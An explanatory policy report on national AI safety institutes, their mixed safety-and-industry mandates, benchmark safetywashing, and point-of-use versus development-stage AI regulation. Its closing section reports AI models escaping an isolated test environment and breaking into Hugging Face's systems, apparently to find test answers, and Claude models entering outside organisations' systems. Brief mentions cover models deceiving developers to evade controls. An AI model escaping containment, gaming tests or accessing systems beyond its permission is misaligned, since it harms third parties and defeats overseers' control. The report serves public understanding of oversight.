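# Promoting safe AI development and regulating AI use: what a national AI safety research institute can and cannot do

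## What a national AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and studies its risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By October 2024, five more jurisdictions had the same or something similar, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Unlike regulators, most of these bodies have only a research mandate, a legal or ministerial instruction to study, test and advise, with no power to make rules, enforce them or otherwise compel anyone. Such a mandate is enough for some problems, but others need legal powers. Telling them apart requires care with the word "safety", which covers several different activities.

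### Frontier models and evaluations

The institutes deal mainly with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and translate a letter, whereas a narrow system might only read X-rays. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments signed a declaration that defined frontier models as those which "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is, and testers have to begin again with each big release.

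An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. A safeguard can be training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, or a filter that blocks them. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model.

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a new model in three weeks and gives a national institute early access. A tester there sets up a copy of a small firm's computer network and finds that people of ordinary skill break in with the model's help but fail without it.

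Reaching a finding like that takes more than a list of questions, because a model's performance depends heavily on its scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it run programs, see the results and try again. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains in a cost estimate of the American institute's work that evaluators must try different set-ups to bring out a model's full ability. They then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved the problem or found the answer by brute force, and whether a failure was due only to a faulty question. A tester who skipped this work could clear a model without finding abilities that a patient criminal would later bring out.

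### Why governments wanted their own testers

The company in the example may well have run a similar test itself, but a government with no testers would have only the company's word for the result, if it heard about it at all. IFP, a think tank, argues that competition keeps much knowledge about frontier models secret, and that the briefings policymakers do get tend to be infrequent and sanitised. IFP wants a larger budget for the American institute, so it has reason to present the gap as wide, but its main example is concrete. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure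 still had no access to it.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled. The institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, called recent advances "impactful, rapid, and unpredictable". If developers cannot foresee what their next model will do, a government can learn little from their plans, and somebody has to test the model once it exists.

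### Founding, renaming and the international network

The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak announced it at the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues credit the British with the basic model, which the American and Japanese institutes followed closely.

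In February 2025, the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on security risks (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025). The initials stayed the same, so "UK AISI" refers to the institute both before and after the change.

The American body has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining in the 

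The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. By November 2026 the US centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The likely reason is the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump used the order to tell federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre's job changed less than its name. The current task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens with the June 2025 wording, with "SI" in place of "AI". "The US centre" is a safer label than any of its three names.

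The institutes also formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The US Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and NIST reports that it has published key practices and open questions on measurement under that name. The network and both national institutes have now dropped "safety" from their names. The invented cyberattack would still interest everyone involved, since both national institutes treat cyber risk as a core part of their work.

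### Departments, staff and money

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. The institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, puts its staff at about 200, more than 100 of them technical.

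Its budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025/26. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026) but did not say over how many years, so the annual amount is still unclear.

The US centre is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. Araujo and colleagues put its staff at around a dozen in 2024, and NIST's page on the centre gives no current headcount. Congress provided $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the centre's working budget at about $15 million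 because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

The centre's funding may increase. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million for the centre and 34 new AI posts in the NIST programme that houses it, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). IFP estimates that $26 million a year would pay for basic evaluations and baseline standards, but that doing everything the administration has asked of the centre would cost at least $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to write the centre into law, told a hearing in July 2026 that it needed closer to $100 million. His bill provides $20 million. Funding matters because it affects what the centre can pay its staff. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that people able to test these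 models can easily earn more in the private sector.

### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and find that they shared three traits. All were technical bodies inside government, all had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no general responsibility for AI in their countries, and none had regulatory powers. The researchers contrast them with the EU AI Office, which also evaluates models but has regulatory powers.

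The study rests on three bodies that were all less than a year old, and its authors offer it as a simplified snapshot. The traits have aged unevenly since. UK AISI is still plainly technical, with at least half its staff in technical jobs. The safety mandate has shifted, more so in Washington than in London. The US centre now has instructions to assess the state of international competition and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is trade policy more than safety. The lack of regulatory powers has held up best, at least on paper. NIST describes voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards, and 

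 's account of UK AISI's work mentions testing, research and technical standards, none of which is a power to compel.

For the tester in the example, this means the company lent the model by choice, and the institute cannot order the company to hold it back.

### Promotion, research, standards and regulation

Four activities could follow from the tester's finding. One organisation may carry out several of them, as the EU AI Office does, so its name is a poor guide to which activity it is performing at a given time.

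Promotion means using money, advice, publicity or persuasion to encourage developers to build AI more safely than they otherwise would. Here the institute could urge the company to delay the release, put it in touch with network security professionals, or pay outside teams to work on better safeguards. UK AISI already spends money this way through its Alignment Project, which has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams working on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. These measures can make the careful choice cheaper or more attractive, but the company still decides.

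Safety research means finding out what AI systems can do, what harm could follow and which measures reduce it. Evaluation is part of this research. After testing what a model can do, the tester could study how much it helps different users. It may enable a novice to carry out a burglary or only save an expert an afternoon, and those results call for different responses. The tester could also test a new safeguard by trying to get around it. This work gives the company and the government new information, but it does not itself change the model's release date.

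A safety standard is an agreed written specification of how to measure, build or manage something safely. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. After the cyberattack finding, a standard could specify how to run such a test, so that results from different laboratories are comparable, or which safeguards a model with this ability should have. The US centre is working on measurement, and its draft on evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model, is open for public comment until February 2027. Drafting and consultation take months, so a standard would probably come too late for a model due out in three weeks, but it would help with the next one if the developer chose to follow it.

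Safety regulation means binding safety rules, backed by a public body that can check compliance and impose consequences. Under the right statute, a regulator could require the company to submit the model for testing, report the results, and withhold the model until the safeguard worked. It could fine the company for releasing the model anyway. The regulator would still need someone able to run the test, because without test results it would have little basis for blocking this release while allowing another.

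## Two meanings of promoting safe AI

Governments use the phrase "promoting safe AI" for two different activities. Safety promotion encourages developers to build AI more safely. Industry promotion encourages people to build, buy and invest in AI, and presents a country's AI as safe partly for that purpose. Safety promotion succeeds if AI does less harm, even if companies sell less of it, whereas industry promotion succeeds if companies sell more.

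A government can promote AI safety by paying for research, as the UK does through the Alignment Project. It can also give away testing tools, as UK AISI does with Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which outside researchers use. Other options are writing guidance, training evaluators, and helping AI auditing firms find customers. Much of this also helps the industry grow, so a single mandate can easily include both kinds of promotion.

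### Mandates that contain both

The US centre has such a mandate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks, several of which are safety promotion or the research behind it. The centre is to work on voluntary standards and agreements with developers, and to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. Its tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems.

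The same list includes tasks that promote industry. The centre is instructed to resist foreign regulation and to work with another part of NIST to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick added that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". Another task, assessing American and adversary systems and the state of international competition, could serve either purpose, depending on how officials use the results.

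These tasks can conflict. Suppose the centre finds a serious weakness in an American model. As a tester, it has reason to publish the finding, or at least to press the developer for a fix. But a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify a new rule on American models, and the centre is supposed to argue against such rules. The department did not say which task takes priority in such a case.

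Commentators read the announcement in opposite ways. Paulo Carvao (2025), writing the next day, noted its "somewhat contradictory language", which promised that the centre would hold AI to national security standards but that those standards would not limit innovators. A month later Carvao called the renaming a pivot from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group ARI in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took the more favourable view that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. The task list supports both readings, because the testing work continued and the centre also acquired a trade mission.

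The British example is less stark. It concerns assurance, the independent checking of claims about an AI system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) presents assurance both as a way to show whether AI systems deserve trust and as an industry worth growing. The department counted over 524 companies in the British assurance market and valued it at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to wider AI use.

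Helping this market promotes safety if the checks are good enough to catch faults. The growth figures cannot show whether they are, because a lenient check adds as much to the economy as a strict one at the same price. The department also counts companies' checks of their own systems as assurance and acknowledges that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. Much of the forecast growth could therefore happen with little increase in independent checking.

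### The conflict-of-interest argument

Critics of mixed mandates fear that a body judged by an industry's growth will discount bad news about the industry. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The people who set the body's budget and choose its head judge it at least partly by how fast the industry grows.
2. Some safety findings would slow that growth if the body published them or acted on them.
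3. The body has discretion over what to test, how hard to look, how much proof to require and how to word the result.
4. People with discretion tend to use it in favour of whatever others judge them on, often without noticing.

If all four hold, the body's findings will be more favourable than the evidence supports, even if nobody lies. In the hypothetical cyberattack test, a tester whose director has promised ministers a thriving AI sector might stop after trying three set-ups, or ask for another round of confirmation while the release date passes.

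Defenders of a mixed mandate can rightly say that disasters are bad for business, so a far-sighted promoter should want safety too. But timing weakens that incentive, because a delayed release costs a company money this quarter, whereas an accident may never happen, or may happen after the current director has left.

Setting up a separate safety agency changes only who judges the safety work and by what measure. The agency still has discretion, and its findings still cost companies money. If it answers to the same minister, and the minister cares mainly about growth, separating it may achieve little.

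### Three American precedents

American governments have acted on this argument at least three times, with different degrees of conviction.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed nuclear power and regulated it. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies took over on 19 January 1975, according to the official history by Wellock and Boyle (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received the regulatory work, and the Energy Research and Development Administration received the rest. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, cited growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between regulating the industry and promoting its technology as one reason for the change. The country was also short of energy, and the committee wanted a single agency to run energy research.

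The committee called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished". The division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff and one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC as a whole had technical facilities worth $9.7 billion. The commissioners spent their time mainly on developing the technology and left daily regulation to a director. This supports a mild version of the conflict argument, in which safety gets less money and attention than development, even though no one suppresses a finding.

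However, the regulators' position was already improving before the split. Their share of the combined budget for civilian reactor development and regulation rose from 3.8% in 1969 to 14% in 1974. Regulatory spending per nuclear plant, counting plants on order, also more than doubled. Public pressure may explain the rise, since critics had attacked the AEC's safety rules throughout the 1960s. According to the NRC, by 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should handle development and regulation.

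Aviation is a weaker precedent than people often suppose. Congress had made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for both the safety of flying and its development. Martha Lunken, a former FAA inspector, traces the change in this dual mandate to the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 in May 1996, after which critics accused the agency of letting cost-cutting affect safety (*What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*). The *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which became law on 9 October, made safety and security the FAA's highest priority and removed some of the language about promotion.

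The House had wanted to remove more of that language, but the Senate wanted to keep a duty to encourage civil aviation, and the final law kept it. In the conference report, House and Senate negotiators said they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, and meant the provision to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. The U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce* still requires the FAA's head to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. Congress therefore changed the order of priorities but left both jobs with one agency.

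The third agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased offshore land to oil companies, policed their safety and collected their payments to the government. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. On 19 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, signed Secretarial Order 3299 to break up the agency, without waiting for a new statute. He said it had "three distinct and conflicting missions", according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). One new bureau would manage leasing, another would enforce safety and environmental rules, and a separate office would collect the revenue. The leasing and safety bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary, so they were only partly separated.

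The separation ended on 10 July 2026, when the department merged the two bureaus again under Order 3451, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. The order attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to failures by companies. It says that having two bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff, and that one bureau can make better use of its experts. But it keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, so the department still accepts the argument for separation for part of the old agency's work.

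Opponents dispute the order's account of the disaster. The environmental group NRDC points out in *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that an independent commission found dangerous conflicts of interest in the old arrangement. Both accounts can be true, because companies can cause a blowout that a better regulator would have prevented. Democratic lawmakers have asked Congress's auditor to investigate whether the department is "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. They also object to a proposed 20% cut in the two bureaus' combined staff, which could weaken inspections even if the merger does not.

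These cases show that politicians of different periods took the conflict seriously. They cannot show how often it does harm, since governments rarely reorganise an agency that nobody is complaining about. All three agencies could regulate companies, which the British and American AI institutes cannot do. In an institute that only does research, the bias would affect which tests it ran and how it described the results, and outsiders would find that harder to spot than a lax inspection.

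### What separation costs

The usual objection to splitting a body is that it also splits the body's expertise. Congress faced this problem in 1974, when it divided the Atomic Energy Commission into a nuclear regulator and a development agency. Under the original bill, the regulator would have relied on the development agency's staff or outside contractors for safety research. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought this would leave the separation incomplete. It gave the regulator its own research office, expected most of the Commission's 54 safety research managers to move there, and guaranteed access to the development agency's laboratories. It estimated the net cost of setting up both agencies at about $4 million a year, which was small compared with the regulator's planned operating budget of $125.4 million.

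A government could copy that design for AI, but it would have fewer staff to split. The AEC's regulatory division had 1,400 staff in 1974, while the US centre had around a dozen fifty years later. Two teams of six would probably do worse than one of twelve, particularly when companies pay far more for the same skills. The expertise argument is therefore much stronger for a small institute than for the AEC.

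A second reply is that companies that lend their models by choice may be more willing to show a weakness to a helpful partner than to an official who could fine them. This is plausible, but enforcers can win cooperation too. In the same 1996 act, the U.S. Congress let the FAA withhold safety information that people had volunteered, if disclosure would discourage them from providing it and withholding it was consistent with the agency's safety duties. The drawback is that the public may never see the information.

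The cooperation argument also does not justify giving testers a duty to promote the industry. It does support keeping testers separate from enforcement, and it is relevant to proposals for a separate British regulator. An institute can be a helpful partner to companies by offering good tests, expert advice and discretion about trade secrets, without being judged by their sales. The US centre would lose very little testing expertise if it gave up its trade tasks, because resisting foreign regulation and evaluating a model require different skills.

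### Safety research that improves the product

Even an institute that only promoted safety might also promote the industry, because some safety research makes models more capable. A model that follows instructions better is less likely to do something its user did not want, and it is also a better product. A government that funds this work as safety research may be subsidising development that companies would have paid for anyway.

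Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested part of this worry in *Safetywashing*, whose title is their word for presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. They asked whether more capable models automatically got better scores on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions. They then used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted mix of those scores on which the models differed most. This mix captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as an overall capability score. Finally, they used the Spearman correlation to compare each model's rank on capability with its rank on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings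 are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
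| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the first three benchmarks in the table were hardly distinct from tests of capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. The negative correlations matter as much, because they show that general progress made some dangers worse. More capable models were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

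The choice of formula for measuring calibration could decide the result. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Lower scores are better. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, while one that is right 95% of the time scores about 0.05. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, but a measure of the calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

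The models in the study are now very old, so the exact numbers are out of date. The study also tested whether capable models score well on safety, not whether safety research makes models more capable. A high correlation between capability and a safety score is a reason to doubt that a grant for raising that score buys any extra safety, but it does not show that the grant speeds up AI development.

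Later studies support the doubts about benchmarks, though their findings are less clear-cut. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, so they may not have been measuring the same thing. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model, but its results were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests.

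Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of 21 real models on the main score. That score correlated at 0.76 with a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16 with that test. They also warn about small samples, because an apparent trade-off between two safety measures, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they compared 18.

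*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that automating AI research could speed up work on both safety and capabilities, but that safety may gain less because it is harder to measure. If so, developing better safety tests would be a good use of public money, even where other safety research is hard to tell apart from product development.

Better control over a model can also help people who want to misuse it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for making AI follow its operator's wishes could make a malicious operator more dangerous, though it says the size of this effect is an open empirical question. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use the same techniques, but opposes halting the research because badly aligned models already do harm and more autonomous ones could do greater harm.

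Both problems suggest conditions a public funder could attach to its grants. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark be reported with its correlation with capability, and *Misalignment or misuse?* proposes that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of possible misuse. A funder that asked for both would still have to judge each project, but would know more about whether it was funding safety or a better product.

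## Regulating AI development and regulating AI use

A funder can attach conditions to its grants, but a company that takes no public money can ignore them. To bind every company, a government needs regulation, and it has to choose at which stage the rules apply. Development-stage regulation covers how a company trains, tests, secures and releases a model, and how it uses the model internally. Point-of-use regulation covers what people may do with an AI system and how they must do it. Regulators that already oversee a sector such as medicine or finance often enforce it. Britain relies mainly on point-of-use regulation, although UK AISI mostly studies the models themselves, often before release.

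### Five stages at which a rule can apply

The company in the cyberattack example first trains its model on a large amount of text. Its engineers then use the model, perhaps to write software. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. Next the company releases the model. Another firm builds it into a product, such as a recruitment tool that employers use to sort job applications.

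Rules on training bind developers and anyone who collects data for them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to personal data that developers scrape from websites. Draft guidelines from the EU's data protection board say that everyone involved must assess how the law applies at each step, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

Rules on internal deployment also bind the developer. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", including those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This kind of incident can happen before the model is released.

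Rules on release bind whoever makes or supplies the model or tool. Britain has passed such rules too. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, said that new offences in the Crime and Policing Bill would criminalise AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. The bill has since become an act. Offences of this kind apply to the tool itself, so police can act before anyone uses it to make an image.

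Rules on AI products apply to the firms that build models into them. Since 2 August 2026, for example, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Rules on use apply to the organisation that uses the product, often called the deployer. British equality law, for example, forbids employers from discriminating against job applicants, whether a manager or a program sorts the applications.

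A rule on AI development can affect every later product and use, but lawmakers have to write it before they know what most of those will be. They can tailor a rule on use closely to its setting, but many more organisations have to follow it, and most of them can change little about the underlying model.

### Britain's point-of-use position

In July 2025 an MP asked the government to assess the merits of regulating AI at the point of use and at the point of development. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" and that expert regulators were best placed to do it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Clark did not discuss regulating development. Clark gave the same answer, word for word, when asked whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers.

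According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan said in November 2025 that regulators should deal with "the vast majority" of AI, including AI agents, at the point of use because it was "a general-purpose technology, with a wide range of applications". Narayan repeated this reason in almost the same words the following February.

"Most" and "the vast majority" leave room for exceptions. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised such an exception, with binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Ministers have become less definite since the 2025 answers. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) said the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions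 under consideration".

The argument for regulating AI at the point of use has three premises: the harm a general-purpose technology does depends on the context in which people use it, sector regulators know those contexts, and rules on the model itself would burden many harmless uses to prevent a few harmful ones. Ministers state the first two premises fairly openly. They mostly imply the third, by linking their approach to fast adoption and growth.

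The premise about context is true of many harms, but not all. A wrong drug dose is harmless in a novel but could kill someone in a hospital. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that other harms come from the model itself and that only its developer can reduce them. The examples are a model that starts sexual conversations with children, one that makes it easier to hack a bank or build a biological weapon, and one that escapes human control. Ritchie is a Labour supporter urging the party to keep its manifesto promise, so the essay is advocacy, but its examples still show that the exceptions include some of the worst harms.

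Sector regulators, such as those in medicine, know their fields far better than a general AI regulator would, including the harm a missed diagnosis can do. But that knowledge is of limited use if the regulator's powers do not cover the product. The Online Safety Act covers generative AI services that let users share content with one another, search live websites or publish pornography, according to a January 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A chatbot that did none of these could fall outside the act. By May the government had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, Narayan told MPs in an exchange published by Westminster Brief.

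*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found the same problem on a larger scale. Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them, and the committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". The government has also promised to help regulators build their AI capabilities, which suggests that knowing their sector is not enough.

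Some rules on models burden harmless uses more than others. Ritchie compares AI with cars, for which governments regulate both driving and seatbelts. If every product needs a model that resists attempts to defeat its safeguards, a government can require this of a few developers instead of thousands of firms that build on their models and lack both the expertise and the access to do it. This argument is strong for safeguards that nearly everyone wants, but weaker for rules that remove useful abilities. For example, a model that refuses every question about viruses is less useful to doctors.

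Lawmakers can limit the burden by exempting smaller developers. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency and incident reports only from developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. Under the bill, states could still regulate deployment. A threshold based on computing power can miss a dangerous model trained with less of it, but this one would exempt almost every firm that only uses AI.

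### A biased hiring tool

A recruitment firm builds a tool on a general model and sells it to employers. The tool ranks women slightly below equally qualified men. This case suits point-of-use regulation. The bias matters because it affects hiring decisions, which employers make and in which equality law already forbids such bias. A rule for all general models could hardly specify how to rank candidates for every job.

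But the employer may not be able to find the bias. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of men but only 16% of women with the same qualifications. An employer with 50 female applicants would shortlist about eight of them instead of ten, which could easily be chance. Across 500 such employers, the tool would shortlist about 4,000 women instead of 5,000, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. Only the vendor, or a regulator able to collect data from many employers, would see the pattern.

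The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot or prevent the harm. It wants duties to prevent harm to fall on those best able to prevent it, and its 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). People are often unaware that AI has affected a decision about them, so few would know to complain. The committee took evidence on AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

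For the hiring tool, the missing duty belongs mostly with the vendor, at the integration stage. The EU has taken this route in its AI Act, which classes recruitment tools as high-risk and puts duties on their providers as well as their users. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027. Britain is still considering rules for employers. A minister told the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) hearing that the government had opened a consultation on 8 July 2026 on technology that tracks workers or helps make decisions about them, with options from statutory guidance to regulation.

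### A model that helps with weapons

Regulating AI at the point of use works poorly against terrorists. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and someone prepared to commit it will not obey a rule about how chatbots may be used. Nor does any sector regulator supervise that person. Police may catch some plotters in time, but the developer can make the model less useful to all of them by adding safeguards or limiting who has access.

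Context still matters, because the same answer could help a vaccine researcher. A sensible rule would therefore let developers keep some knowledge of biology in their models. It might give them three duties that apply before use: testing how much a model helps a novice, showing that its safeguards hold, and checking who is asking before the model gives its most dangerous help.

Someone also has to decide who gets access to a dangerous model. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities, and chose which businesses could use it early to strengthen their defences. UK AISI examined the model, but Ritchie points out that the British government had no formal influence over the choice. The company may have chosen well, but it made a national security decision that a regulator could have made and explained to Parliament.

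The main objection to a British rule is that the danger can come from abroad. If Britain banned a foreign model, people elsewhere could still use it to make a virus that spreads to Britain, and the ban might even deny British scientists help in finding a cure. Ritchie grants some of this but replies that attackers have the advantage in biology, because someone making a virus can fail and try again, while a late vaccine comes too late for many people. Access to a model might therefore do little for defence, and British criminals would have access too. This is a good reason not to count on defensive use, but it does not address the threat from abroad. A British rule would do most against weapons made with models that British users can reach only through the developer's own service.

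### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A company that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, repair a fault or withdraw the model. It cannot reliably do any of this after publishing them for download, because other people can then run the model on their own computers, alter it, and train it to comply with requests it previously refused.

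Release is therefore the last point at which a rule on the developer can prevent harm. Rules on use can still be enforced against a hospital or bank that adopts the model, because a regulator can find it, but they have little effect on a criminal running a copy at home. The case for testing before release is stronger for downloadable models than for others because a mistaken release cannot be reversed. The Commons committee's November report lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in British law.

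For many of these models, though, Britain cannot easily enforce a release rule. The committee says firms based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, and Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights. At the July hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard suggested that Britain could not stop models going out. Narayan agreed, adding that Britain could not stop very capable Chinese ones either. Narayan instead proposed "societal hardening", which means preparing infrastructure, businesses and the public to withstand attacks that use AI.

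This seriously limits development-stage rules, but the problem is jurisdiction, so it does little to support regulating AI at the point of use instead. An anonymous user abroad is at least as hard to regulate as a Chinese company with offices and customers. Either approach would also require better defences.

A ban on publishing weights would also have drawbacks. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the company's security team used open models to reconstruct the attack. Small firms and researchers depend on such models because they can run and study them without a developer's permission. Requiring evidence of safety before release would be a better response than a ban, provided testers assumed that users would remove the safeguards.

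### The July 2026 incidents

The Hugging Face attack came from an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that the models had got out of an isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for answers to the test (OpenAI, 2026). One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's models had broken out, whereas the Claude models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. According to their instructions, they had no such access and were in a simulation. The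 earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

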